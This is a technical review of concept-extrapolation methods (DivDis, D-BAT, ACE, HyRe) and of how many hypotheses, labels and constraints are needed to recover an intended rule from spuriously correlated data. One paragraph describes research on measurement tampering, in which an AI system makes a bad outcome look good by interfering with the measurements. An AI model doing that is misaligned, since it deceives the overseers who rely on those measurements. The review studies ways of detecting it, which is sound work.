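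The accuracies are nevertheless close to chance on CIFAR-10 and well below chance for the worst group of birds. Networks can also easily learn many patterns, and earlier work that Benoit and colleagues cite found many such patterns in CIFAR-10 that match no human category. Excluding noise therefore leaves an unknown number of hypotheses, possibly far more than two heads can cover.

D-BAT and DivDis often do well with two heads on target sets of hundreds or thousands of images. The counting results show that diversity alone could not guarantee this, even with hundreds of heads, so Benoit and colleagues conclude that the heads must also be biased towards rules that suit the task. Their Waterbirds results support this. When the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9 to 81.3 per cent for DivDis and from 25.3 to 59.1 per cent for D-BAT. The agreement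 scores hardly changed, falling to 0.86 for both methods. The heads learned structured rules with or without pretraining, but with it the rules were much more often about birds.

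## What happens in experiments when heads are added?

Training more heads might help when two miss the intended rule, but most experiments with DivDis and ACE use only two, and few vary the number. Extra heads have helped in artificial tasks with several known features, but they have done little or nothing to improve the best head's accuracy on photographs.

### Artificial tasks

The simplest test is the earlier task of classifying points in a square, with target points in all four quarters. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads, each a linear classifier, and the boundaries spread across the whole range of lines that fit the source data. This range includes the diagonal, the simplest rule and the one existing methods learn.

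The DivDis loss helps to explain why the heads spread out instead of clustering at the two ends of the range. The horizontal and vertical lines are the only independent pair here, so 20 heads can't all have zero mutual information with each other. But mutual information falls fastest when two nearly identical heads first move apart. Going from full agreement to disagreement on 5 per cent of points lowers it from 1 bit to 0.71, whereas going from 45 to 50 per cent lowers it by less than 0.01 bits. Over all 190 pairs, the total is about 73 bits if the heads are evenly spaced by disagreement rate, and 90 bits if ten cluster at each end. With even spacing, every consistent line would disagree with its nearest head on at most 1.3 per cent of points.

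This is good coverage, but the task is as easy as the earlier one with smile cut-offs, because a single number, the angle, describes every consistent line.

Lee and colleagues also trained sets of two, three and five heads on a three-dimensional version and measured how strongly each head's answers correlated with each input. Independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the inputs, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one input each.

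A harder test uses the collages of four small images, in which any one part determines the source label. The table gives the best head's accuracy for each part when the four vary independently, so chance is 50 per cent.

| Part that determines the label | DivDis, two heads | DivDis, four heads | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
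| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Vehicle | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

A head that is almost perfect on digits can be right only about half the time on the other parts. With two heads, the second must therefore account for both the 66.5 and the 62.5 per cent scores, so it mixes house numbers and clothing. Four heads do better on both, but none of them learns much about vehicles. The pattern was similar on collages with twice the resolution, where the house-number score rose from 63.9 to 73.0 per cent and the vehicle score only from 51.7 to 52.7 per cent.

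Lee and colleagues conclude that using the correct number of heads is crucial. A developer who doesn't know how many features match the label can't follow this advice, and even four is the correct number only if the intended rule uses one part alone. By the earlier count, 16,384 rules based on four binary features fit the source data, 166 of them monotone, and the test checks only four of these rules.

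The gradient penalty described earlier does better on the vehicles, but it needs many more models. Its best vehicle score was 55.8 per cent with 8 separate networks and 58.4 per cent with 16. When Lee and colleagues made 16 or 32 heads share a body, the penalty found the digits and scored about 50 per cent on everything else.

### Two to five hypotheses on photographs

Benoit and colleagues asked whether adding hypotheses could make up for a less suitable network. They first compared networks with different architectures and pretraining, using two hypotheses each. They then took the second-best network for each method and dataset and increased the number of hypotheses to five. The table shows the accuracy of the best hypothesis, averaged over three runs. For Waterbirds-CC, this is accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

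| Dataset and method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 67.7 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 79.2 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 70.7 |

The largest gain from extra hypotheses is 2.3 points, for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC. This is well within the noise, since the two-head score has a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The DivDis decline on Office-Home is small but larger than the variation between runs. Benoit and colleagues also found that changing the number of hypotheses on the digit-and-vehicle images did not compensate for an unsuitable disagreement rate.

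D-BAT never changes a finished model, so the best score in its set can't fall as models are added. That score stayed at 57.1 per cent, but the third, fourth and fifth models individually reached only 45.0, 45.5 and 44.5 per cent. These low scores fit the earlier finding that, with two labels, a third D-BAT model does best by hedging. On Office-Home, which has 65 labels, the later models scored about the same as the second, so they added almost nothing.

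The last column shows how much the choice of network matters. Even with the best number of hypotheses, the second-best network remained between 10.6 and 18.8 points behind the best one. On Office-Home, the best network was a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. With ordinary training and a single hypothesis, it scored 75.9 per cent, 13 points more than five D-BAT models with the second-best network. With the same transformer, DivDis scored 5 points lower than ordinary training.

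A second hypothesis helped much more on Waterbirds-CC. The best network there, a ResNet50 with the same kind of pretraining, scored 30.1 per cent with ordinary training, 67.7 with D-BAT and 70.5 with DivDis. So even a good network still needs diversity when the spurious correlation is complete.

A developer would find it hard to pick the right network in advance. The vision transformer that did best on Office-Home scored 57.2 per cent on Waterbirds-CC with D-BAT but only 22.7 with DivDis. ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide either, since the network with the highest ImageNet score scored well below the best one in every case.

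### Larger sets

Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the ResNet50 that had performed best with two heads. The best head performed worse as the number of heads increased. They did not try this with D-BAT because training so many separate models would have taken too much compute.

Rubinstein and colleagues had more success with large sets of models on ImageNet, but mainly when they averaged the models' predictions. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, a single model scored 44.7 per cent, an average of five diverse models scored 48.7, and an average of 50 scored 53.8. When the researchers used test labels to pick the best individual model from each set, their sets did only about as well as the best conventional sets. Averaging can cancel out the mistakes of models that all approximate the same rule.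 Concept extrapolation needs one model that has learned the intended rule, so the best individual model's score is more relevant here than the average's.

Their experiments also include an extreme case of diversity without accuracy. They tuned a set of five models to detect corrupted images, and the models gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones. The set was the best detector of corrupted images in the comparison, but it classified only 1.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

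*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results from training 100 heads on a language model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The heads add only 0.03 per cent to the model's two billion parameters. The method, HyRe, keeps the heads different by adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each one, instead of using a disagreement penalty.

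HyRe then combines the heads using a few labelled examples from the intended user. Each head's weight is proportional to

exp(−number of errors on those examples),

so one extra error reduces a head's weight to about 37 per cent of what it would have been. With at most five examples for each user or task, this improved accuracy by 20 per cent across 32 personalisation tasks. These tasks involve many different preferences, so they are further from the two-concept setting than Waterbirds is.

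A test with two conflicting preferences gives some idea of how well the 100 heads cover the possibilities. With equal weights, the heads predicted judgements about harmlessness with 50.9 per cent accuracy. Reweighting them for harmlessness raised this to 57.7 per cent, while fine-tuning the model directly on harmlessness data reached 73.3 per cent, so reweighting closed less than a third of the gap. Either no combination of the heads represents that preference well, or there were too few examples to find one that does. The researchers say that reweighting can't recover a target outside the range of the heads, and report that it works poorly when the inputs change severely.

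### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

Concept extrapolation can also be applied to an agent's goals. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used ACE in a simple platform game where the agent starts on the left and has to collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. The coin was at the far right in every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in random places.

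The ACE agent first recorded images from the opening 50 time-steps of 50 of the new levels, without receiving any reward. From these and the training data, it produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for each goal. A person compared an image that scored highly under one hypothesis with one that scored highly under the other, and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time-steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

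| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent mostly got the coin when it happened to run into it. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

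Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the CoinRun challenge, which is too strong a claim for an agent that misses the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Some of the misses may come from poor play instead of a wrong goal, but the comparison can't separate the two because it doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels. Two hypotheses were enough to find the goal the researchers wanted, but they were looking for one of two goals they already knew about. A third goal, "touch the coin when it is next to the right-hand wall", also fits every training level, and an agent with that goal would ignore most of the coins in the test.

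### Why didn't extra heads help on photographs?

One possible reason is poor optimisation. Benoit and colleagues' formula sums the source losses but averages the disagreement term over all pairs of heads. With K heads, each head belongs to K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so its share of that average is 2/K, which is 1 for two heads but only 1/32 for 64. As heads are added, the disagreement term therefore has less weight in each head's training, while the weight of its source loss stays the same.

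Benoit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a preliminary investigation. They found that training did not reduce the disagreement term well with more than about eight heads, and suggested penalising the most similar pair instead of the average. A developer could also increase the term's weight in proportion to K. Poor optimisation plausibly explains the decline up to 64 heads, but it is a less convincing explanation for sets of three to five. The dilution also does not affect D-BAT, which trains one model at a time.

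A second possibility is that the loss gives extra heads the wrong target even when training works perfectly. DivDis has its own version of D-BAT's hedging problem. Suppose two heads have learned the bird and the background, the four combinations are equally common in the target data, and a third head can use only these two features. The total mutual information between the third head and the other two depends on what it does:

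- Copying either head gives 1 bit.
- Saying "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water gives 0.62 bits, plus a penalty for using that label too rarely.
- Giving each label a 50 per cent chance whenever the bird and background conflict gives 0.38 bits and no penalty.

With only those two features, the third head minimizes its loss by hedging. It can reach zero loss only by using some other feature, and the loss does not depend on whether that feature is useful.

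The network may also lack the features that the intended rule needs, and then adding heads will not help. The large differences between pretrained networks support this explanation for Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. It does not explain the vehicle scores on the collages, because a network reached 68.7 per cent when only the vehicles were informative. DivDis therefore missed a rule that a network could learn. Researchers could separate the two explanations on photographs by freezing a network's features and training one head on plenty of labelled target images. If that head did well, the network had the features and the diversify stage had missed them.

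Finally, the benchmarks may be unable to show what extra heads have learned. Waterbirds-CC was designed around two concepts, and the usual score covers only one of them. A third head that learned the "waterbird on water" rule perfectly would mislabel every waterbird on land and score zero on the worst group, even though it had improved coverage. Office-Home has no deliberately planted second concept. Its training images are product photographs and clip art, and its test images are photographs of real scenes, so nobody has a list of rules that the extra heads ought to find.

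Adding heads did help on the collages, which have four planted concepts. This makes the two-concept design a strong candidate explanation for at least part of the flat results.

Some existing datasets could support tests with more concepts. The celebrity dataset labels 40 attributes, but Lee and colleagues used them in pairs, such as wavy hair with high cheekbones. On that pair, DivDis with two heads scored 67.1 per cent on the worst group, against 71.9 for ordinary training, so its better head was further from the intended rule than an ordinary model. Researchers could select photographs in which three or more attributes always match, rather than two, and check how many of the corresponding rules a model with more heads finds.

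Daniels and colleagues could also have tested more than two concepts when they applied ACE to *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the measurements. One of their two tasks is to detect whether a diamond is still in a vault. Each example comes with several measurements, so there could be several hypotheses about what a positive label means. The researchers combined the measurements into one concept, "every measurement is positive", and trained one head for that and another for the real outcome, so the experiment again tested only two concepts. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the diamond task.

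## Which of the consistent hypotheses need a head?

In the 2022 AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raised the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps getting longer. On almost any day, it is longer than in any data collected before. So any concept could extend normally when the next block arrives, or it could reverse. Filan asked Armstrong whether this means that concepts are splintering all the time.

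Armstrong agreed that they are, and that the space of possible extrapolations is "always huge and growing". But he said the space of useful and acceptable ones is not, and he only wants to find some of those. He compared the problem to adding atoms to a room, where the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly but we can cope by simplifying and using statistics.

The comparison is imperfect because consistent hypotheses make conflicting predictions about a new kind of face. Physicists can ignore how the atoms in a room are arranged, since almost all arrangements produce the same pressure. But averaging over all consistent hypotheses gives no information about the new kind of face, as Mitchell's tied vote showed, so a method has to exclude some of them.

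Filan pointed out that a new feature can be as irrelevant as the length of the blockchain or as important as everyone losing consciousness, and asked how a programmer could write code to distinguish the two. Armstrong replied that a rule that suddenly reverses is more complex, but that he was not counting on complexity to solve the problem. He relied more on evidence that human values don't generally reverse for no reason, and that most people would say they don't want theirs to.

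That is good evidence against the blockchain rule, but the loss functions of DivDis and ACE have no term that uses it. Both methods depend on the target data, the network's preference for simple rules and, in ACE's case, an assumption about where the boundaries of human concepts lie. Each of these can rule out many hypotheses, but that only helps if the intended one remains. Armstrong said that getting the right extrapolation among the candidates may be harder than choosing it.

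### Ignoring differences that the target data never show

One head is enough for each group of hypotheses that give every target image the same label. Lee and colleagues say there are typically far fewer groups than hypotheses, and that the target data in effect determine which differences matter most.

Armstrong's example in the interview uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the source data, a zero above a zero has the label "zero", and a one above a one has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a classifier could use any piece of either digit, such as the upper-left curve of the top zero, so hundreds of features match the label.

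Suppose each digit has 100 stroke features. By the earlier formula, 2^(2^200 − 2) rules fit the source data. Suppose also that the target images include zeros above ones and ones above zeros, but every digit is still whole. All the strokes in a digit then change together, so two rules that use different strokes of the top digit give the same labels. The 200 features behave like two, and the rules fall into only four groups, based on the top digit, the bottom digit, both, or either.

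If the target images also join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, four pieces can vary separately, and there can be up to 16,384 groups. The count depends on how many pieces vary separately in the target data, regardless of how many strokes the images contain.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated this with photographs in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreating an apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it separated them perfectly by using brightness. They then gave their algorithm unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less closely correlated, and it produced a second classifier that did detect tanks. A person could tell which classifier detected tanks by looking at the two pictures on which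 the classifiers disagreed most. Leask and colleagues don't report an accuracy figure, and the task had one alternative, which they already knew about.

Filan's example remains a problem after grouping. If the blockchain reaches the critical length after the source data are collected but before the target data are, the reversed rule disagrees with the normal one on every target image, so it has its own group and D-BAT would reward a model for learning it. If the blockchain reaches that length later, the two rules share a group, and the reversal has no effect until new data arrive.

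The reduction to four groups also assumed that a rule can use only the strokes. A network that can treat each image separately is not limited to the strokes, so grouping must be combined with some other restriction.

One of the groups always contains the intended hypothesis, provided that it fits the source data and the model class can express it. But the same group may also contain an unintended one. If every tank in the unlabelled pictures were in bright light, and every empty forest were dark, "tank" and "bright" would give those pictures the same labels. The network's inductive bias would determine which of the two a head learned, probably brightness. The heads would not disagree about it, so nobody would know that a head could have learned either one.

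This can happen by chance when the two features rarely conflict. If they conflict in one image in a thousand, a target set of a thousand images has a 37 per cent chance of containing no conflicts. Even in a larger target set, about 94 per cent of batches of 64 would contain none. ACE with a 10 per cent bound would still train its heads to disagree on six images in each full batch, and nearly all of those would be images where the features agree.

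Leask and colleagues recommend using new unlabelled data to generate new hypotheses, so the grouping is provisional. A hypothesis without a head can get one when the data begin to separate it from its neighbours. This works if developers can collect the data and retrain the system before it acts on the new situation, but they cannot collect data in advance for some situations.

### Preferring rules that use few features

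Most of the labellings that remain after the grouping are complicated, and networks tend to avoid complicated rules. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured how far this tendency offsets the number of hypotheses, using Boolean functions of seven features. These functions have 128 inputs, and about 2 × 10^19 of them still fit after training on 64 inputs.

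They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but the probability of getting any particular one fell roughly as 2^−K. These effects nearly cancelled, so the network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

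After training, such networks predicted the other 64 labels well when the intended function was simple. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. When Mingard and colleagues used a wider range of starting weights, which weakens the preference for simplicity, trained networks made many more errors on simple functions. An enormous set of consistent functions therefore doesn't prevent ordinary learning when this preference is strong enough.

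Their training and test inputs came from the same distribution, however, and this matters when a limit on complexity is too strict. Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit excluded the intended function, the learners typically could not fit the training data, so a developer would notice the mistake. In the faces task, a limit that excluded the expression rule but allowed the caption rule would still permit a perfect fit to the source data, so the developer would get no such warning.

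#### The sparsity theorem

Aaronson and colleagues use a kind of simplicity that is easier to count. A rule is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n available features. Their theorem assumes that the intended rule f is k-sparse, and that the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ C × [(d + k log n) / ε] × log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules allowed on k features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε on the test data. The test data can differ from the training data in any way, as long as the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution in both.

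The proof has two parts:

1. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features, and searching over these choices adds a term proportional to k log n to the VC dimension. The standard theorem for a class of limited VC dimension then guarantees a small error on data like the training data.
2. Whether f and h disagree on an example depends only on the features that they use. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, the disagreement rate does too.

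Searching through irrelevant features is cheap, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the k log n term.

Sparsity also greatly reduces the number of rules that fit. Suppose n binary features always agree in the source data. There are n rules that follow a single feature. For each pair of features, four rules fit, but two of them follow just one feature and are already in the count. The other two are "both" and "either". There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of rules that use at most two features is

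n + 2 × n(n − 1)/2 = n².

If rules can use up to three features, each set of three features adds 55 more rules. These are the 64 rules counted earlier, minus the nine that use only one or two features.

| Features that agree in training | At most one feature | At most two | At most three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 575 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6,700 | about 4.5 × 10^307 |
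| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 9.1 billion | 2^(2^1000 − 2) |

A million is tiny compared with 2^(2^1000 − 2), but it is still far more heads than anyone trains. Even the thousand single-feature rules are too many for a few heads to cover. If the features vary independently in the target data and each is present half the time, any two of these rules disagree on half of the images, so no head can have an error below 25 per cent on both. To ensure that at least one head has an error below 25 per cent whichever feature is intended, the developer needs a thousand heads.

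The number of hypotheses becomes manageable if the target data also reduce it. If the target data separate the thousand features into only ten bundles, as they separated the strokes in Armstrong's example into only two digits, there are ten rules that use one bundle and 100 that use at most two. Researchers have already trained 100 heads on one network. A set small enough to train could therefore contain the intended hypothesis, but only if there are few bundles and the intended rule uses at most two of them.

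#### What the limit on features removes

Aaronson and colleagues use sparsity to answer the grue puzzle. "Green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date, so limiting hypotheses to one feature excludes "grue". The same limit excludes the blockchain rule.

If rules can use up to two features, both are allowed again. Each pair of a feature that matches the label and a feature that is constant in training adds three rules that fit the training data. For example, suppose one pixel is always red in training. When that pixel is yellow, a rule can reverse the expression rule, label every face happy, or label every face sad. With a thousand features of each type, this adds three million rules to the million in the table.

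The developer can't always avoid this by setting the limit to one feature. The strict rule, which requires both a smile and the caption HAPPY, uses two features, and any limit that keeps it also keeps the expression rule reversed by a yellow pixel. In general, reversing a rule based on a new feature adds one feature to it, so a limit that keeps the intended rule excludes all these reversals only if it equals the number of features in that rule.

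Sparsity gives no reason to prefer the expression to the caption, since each is a single feature. The theorem doesn't help either, because its matching condition fails. Suppose half the faces are smiling and half have the caption HAPPY, in both the source and the target data. Each feature then has the same distribution in both datasets, but their joint distribution differs, since frowning faces marked HAPPY make up none of the source data and a quarter of the target data. If f is the expression rule and h is the caption rule, the theorem therefore places no limit on h's error.

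A second version of the theorem allows some mismatch, as long as anything that occurs in at least a share ε of the test data occurs at least r times as often in the training data. The number of examples needed grows slightly faster than 1/r. If each kind of conflicting face made up 1 per cent of the source data instead of none, r would be 0.04, and the developer would need a little over 25 times as many examples as with matching data. With a complete spurious correlation, r is zero and no number of examples is enough.

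Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on real data. They used 2024 census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, training on Californians and testing on Texans. A penalty on the size of the model's weights controlled how many of the data's 711 columns the model used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
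| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Performance in Texas fell by more than nine points with too many columns and by about five with too few. On the Californian data, performance was nearly the same with 102 columns as with 702, so a developer who had only those data would not know how strong to make the penalty. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association. They measured how much each column's distribution changed between the states, but did not check the joint condition in the theorem.

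Counting features also requires a fixed list of them, and the earlier example of odd-number rules showed how much depends on that list. Aaronson and colleagues have a version of the theorem that needs no such list because it counts directions in the data, which can be mixtures of features. Limiting the number of directions rules out fewer hypotheses. When classifying points in a square, for example, every consistent line depends on only one direction, so a limit of one direction allows them all.

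Armstrong hopes that the intended hypothesis will rank near the top even if it isn't first. In his example, an AI system is trained on videos of happy people, and the hypothesis that best fits the data is that people want such videos. He strongly believes that "people want humans to be happy" would rank below that hypothesis but far above ones about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, though he says he hasn't proved it. If it ranked second, two heads might be enough. But when a thousand features match the label, a thousand rules are tied as the sparsest, so ranking the intended one near the top requires some preference besides sparsity.

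### Expecting concepts to follow clusters

ACE tends to place its boundaries in regions with few examples, and Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts have their boundaries there too. They appeal to the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the concepts that people use. Their method also draws on the *cluster assumption*, an older idea in machine learning that examples form clusters separated by gaps and that all examples in a cluster share a label.

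This assumption can remove almost all the arbitrary labellings. Suppose a thousand target faces form four clusters, one for each combination of expression and caption. If no boundary can cut through a cluster, the number of possible labellings falls from 2^1000 to 16, and the source data reduce these to the same four as before. The earlier feature-based counts used the same restriction, because they gave all images with the same features the same label.

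Excluding rules that split clusters is less effective against rules that reverse. It excludes a rule that reverses when a single pixel turns yellow, because two photographs that differ only in that pixel are almost identical and belong to the same cluster. But a new camera may change every part of the image and put its photographs in clusters of their own. In that case, a rule that reverses for the new camera splits no cluster and is not excluded.

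A stricter requirement, that regions be *convex*, would exclude that rule too. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside. If the regions for "happy" and "sad" are both convex and together fill the space, the boundary between them must be flat. The table shows how five rules that fit the source data do on both tests, with each feature treated as a separate direction in the network's representation of the images.

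| Rule | Features used | Keeps clusters whole | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both expression and caption | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Expression, reversed for a new camera | 2 | Yes | No |
| Expression, reversed when one pixel is yellow | 2 | No | No |
| Odd number of expression, caption and background | 3 | Yes | No |

Requiring a flat boundary allows the strict rule and excludes the reversed ones, which a limit on the number of features does not do. The restriction is only moderate, since 33 of the 64 rules that fit three features that agree in training have a flat boundary. Which rules it excludes also depends on the network's features. Each DivDis head already has a flat boundary in the space of features that the shared body produces, but the body can learn "expression, reversed for a new camera" as a single feature, and a head can then follow that reversed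 rule.

#### Evidence that human concepts are natural in this sense

Daniels and colleagues did not measure whether human concepts have their boundaries in the gaps. In one of their six datasets, they created the gaps themselves by replacing the original task's points, which were spread evenly across four quarters of a square, with a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter. ACE's high accuracy on bird backgrounds fits the assumption, but ACE also differs from DivDis in how it scores disagreement, so comparing them doesn't isolate the assumption's effect.

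More direct evidence about convexity comes from *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023), which measured the regions that human labels occupy inside networks for images, audio, text, human activity and medical images. The regions were approximately convex in all five domains. Training a network further on the labels generally made the regions more convex, as expected. More tellingly, the convexity of a label's region before this training predicted how well the network would later learn the label. However, the study looked at existing human labels, and convexity alone doesn't reveal how many non-human categories have equally convex regions. If there are many, a convexity test keeps them as well.

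The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Daniels and colleagues cite, holds that different networks increasingly organise the world in the same way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise simply because networks get deeper or wider. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which examples are near neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the way this correction was applied could itself have removed the overall convergence, so whether networks converge in overall structure remains open.

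Agreement about neighbours may be enough for ACE, which depends more on which images belong together than on a shared map of all of them. But networks that agree with each other could still differ from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared language models with human categories for 1,049 items and found that the models' clusters broadly matched the categories but missed much of their internal structure. This matters for concept extrapolation because two learners can agree on the familiar members of a category and still extend it differently.

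#### Intended concepts that don't follow the gaps

Requiring concepts to be natural can rule out the intended hypothesis. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on patients with a fever, labelled "ill", and patients with a normal temperature, labelled "healthy". The rule "too hot" and the intended rule, "too hot or too cold", fit this data equally well, but only "too hot" has a single boundary with a convex region on each side. A method that required convex regions for both labels would therefore classify a patient with severe hypothermia as healthy.

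Other human concepts have boundaries where there is no gap in the data. In the census task, 48.2 per cent of the Californians earned more than $50,000, so the boundary was near the middle of the income distribution, where many people fall just to either side. Legal age limits and exam pass marks can have the same problem. A method that moved such a boundary to the nearest gap would learn a different concept from the one its developers wanted.

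The faces task has the opposite problem, because the expression and the caption both form clear clusters. If a photograph has ten such features that can disagree in the target data, the cluster assumption allows a rule for each feature and for every combination that doesn't split a cluster. Some of those combinations may be useful to someone, but the unlabelled images don't identify which ones.

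## Can questions to people or cautious decisions replace a full list?

A developer who cannot train a head for every plausible rule can ask people to label some of the new images, and each label may rule out many hypotheses. Alternatively, the system can act in ways that would be acceptable under many hypotheses, without finding out which one is right.

### How many labels does it take?

If half of the remaining hypotheses classify an image as happy, asking a person to label it rules out half of them. If every question splits the hypotheses this evenly, about log₂ K labels are enough to find the intended one among K, or 20 labels for a million hypotheses.

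In the worst case, finding the right hypothesis among K takes K − 1 labels. Suppose each hypothesis calls a different kind of face happy and every other kind sad. Most labels will be "sad", and each of those rules out only one hypothesis, so a million hypotheses could need 999,999 labels.

With two possible labels, no way of choosing questions can guarantee finding the right one of K hypotheses in fewer than log₂ K questions. The table applies this minimum to ten features that always agree in the source data.

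| Rules that might be intended | Number of rules | Labels needed (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Those using one feature | 10 | 4 |
| Those using at most two | 100 | 7 |
| Those using at most three | 6,700 | 13 |
| All rules | about 4.5 × 10^307 | 1,022 |

In the last row, a person has to label all 1,022 patterns missing from the source data. A rule can give either label to each of these patterns, so the label of one provides no information about the others.

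With a limit on the number of features, finding the right rule by asking people takes far fewer labels than covering every rule takes heads. Covering a thousand single-feature rules took a thousand heads, but ten well-chosen labels can identify the right rule. Even for the million rules that use at most two of a thousand features, labels for about 60 randomly chosen images are probably enough. If the features vary independently and each is present half the time, every wrong rule mislabels at least a quarter of the images. The chance that a particular wrong rule matches all 60 labels is then at most (3/4)^60, or about 3 in 100 million.

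A program can search these rules because the features have names. A neural network has no list of named features, so developers use trained heads to find useful questions.

### Choosing among trained heads

DivDis scores each target image by summing the differences in predicted probability over all pairs of heads. People label the m highest-scoring images, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of them right. If a out of K confident heads classify an image as happy, its score is a(K − a), which is highest when the heads split evenly.

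Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most of their experiments, but one was enough to pick the better of two heads on the digit-and-vehicle images. Choosing which images to label at random worked there with 32 labels. On Waterbirds-CC and the celebrity faces, DivDis with four target labels beat two methods that trained on 128. One of those methods added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer. DivDis needed few labels because it only had to choose between two trained heads. However, it had trained those heads on unlabelled target images, which the other methods did not use.

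Choosing all m images at once can waste labels when there are more than two heads. Suppose four heads follow the expression, the caption, the background and the person's hat. If the first two heads agree with each other and disagree with the last two on all 16 top images, the labels can't distinguish the expression head from the caption head. HyRe, the reweighting method with 100 heads, can avoid this by requesting one label at a time and updating the heads' weights after each answer. It also tolerates mistakes, because a wrong answer lowers a good head's weight without removing the head.

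An appendix to the DivDis paper gives a number of labels that is enough to select the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 × (ln(2N) − ln δ) / Δ².

Here Δ is the gap in error between the best head and the second best. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random examples is likely to be from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head has the lowest measured error. The chance that a given head's measured error is off by more than that is at most 2exp(−mΔ²/2), and adding this up over N heads gives the formula.

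| Heads | Labels for a gap of 50 points | Labels for a gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 877 |
| 100 | 67 | 1,659 |
| 1,000,000 | 141 | 3,501 |

These figures are for 95 per cent confidence. The number of heads has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. The formula assumes that the labelled images are a random sample, so it doesn't cover DivDis's usual method of choosing the images on which the heads disagree most. It also guarantees only the best head in the set, which may still be poor.

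### Asking, retraining and asking again

Developers can get past that limit by adding the new labels to the training data and training new heads. In the earlier example, the developers had only an expression head and a caption head, but wanted the strict rule, which requires both a smile and the caption HAPPY. If a person labels one face of each conflicting kind "sad", only the strict rule fits both answers, so training new heads on all the labels favors that rule.

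Repeated rounds change what the heads are for. They no longer have to include the intended hypothesis from the start, as long as they disagree on images whose labels would rule out many wrong ones. An older method called *query by committee* works this way. It draws a few hypotheses at random from the consistent set and asks about an example on which they disagree. If a share s of the consistent set calls an image happy, K random draws will include both answers with probability

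1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K.

If the consistent hypotheses split 90 to 10 on an image, there is a 65 per cent chance that ten heads drawn at random from them will include both answers. The formula does not include the size of the consistent set, so ten heads are as likely to reveal a useful question when the set contains a million hypotheses as when it contains a hundred.

By the same formula, if only one hypothesis in a thousand gives the intended answer, ten random draws have about a 1 per cent chance of including one that does. Trained heads also aren't random draws. If the network's bias leads every head to follow the caption, the heads will agree on a frowning face marked HAPPY, and nobody will be asked about it. A penalty that encourages disagreement makes this less likely, but it can also lead to questions about differences that don't matter.

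Retraining can fail even after a good question. A flexible network may memorise the two new labels as exceptions and otherwise keep following the caption. If the intended rule is outside the model class, no number of rounds will produce it.

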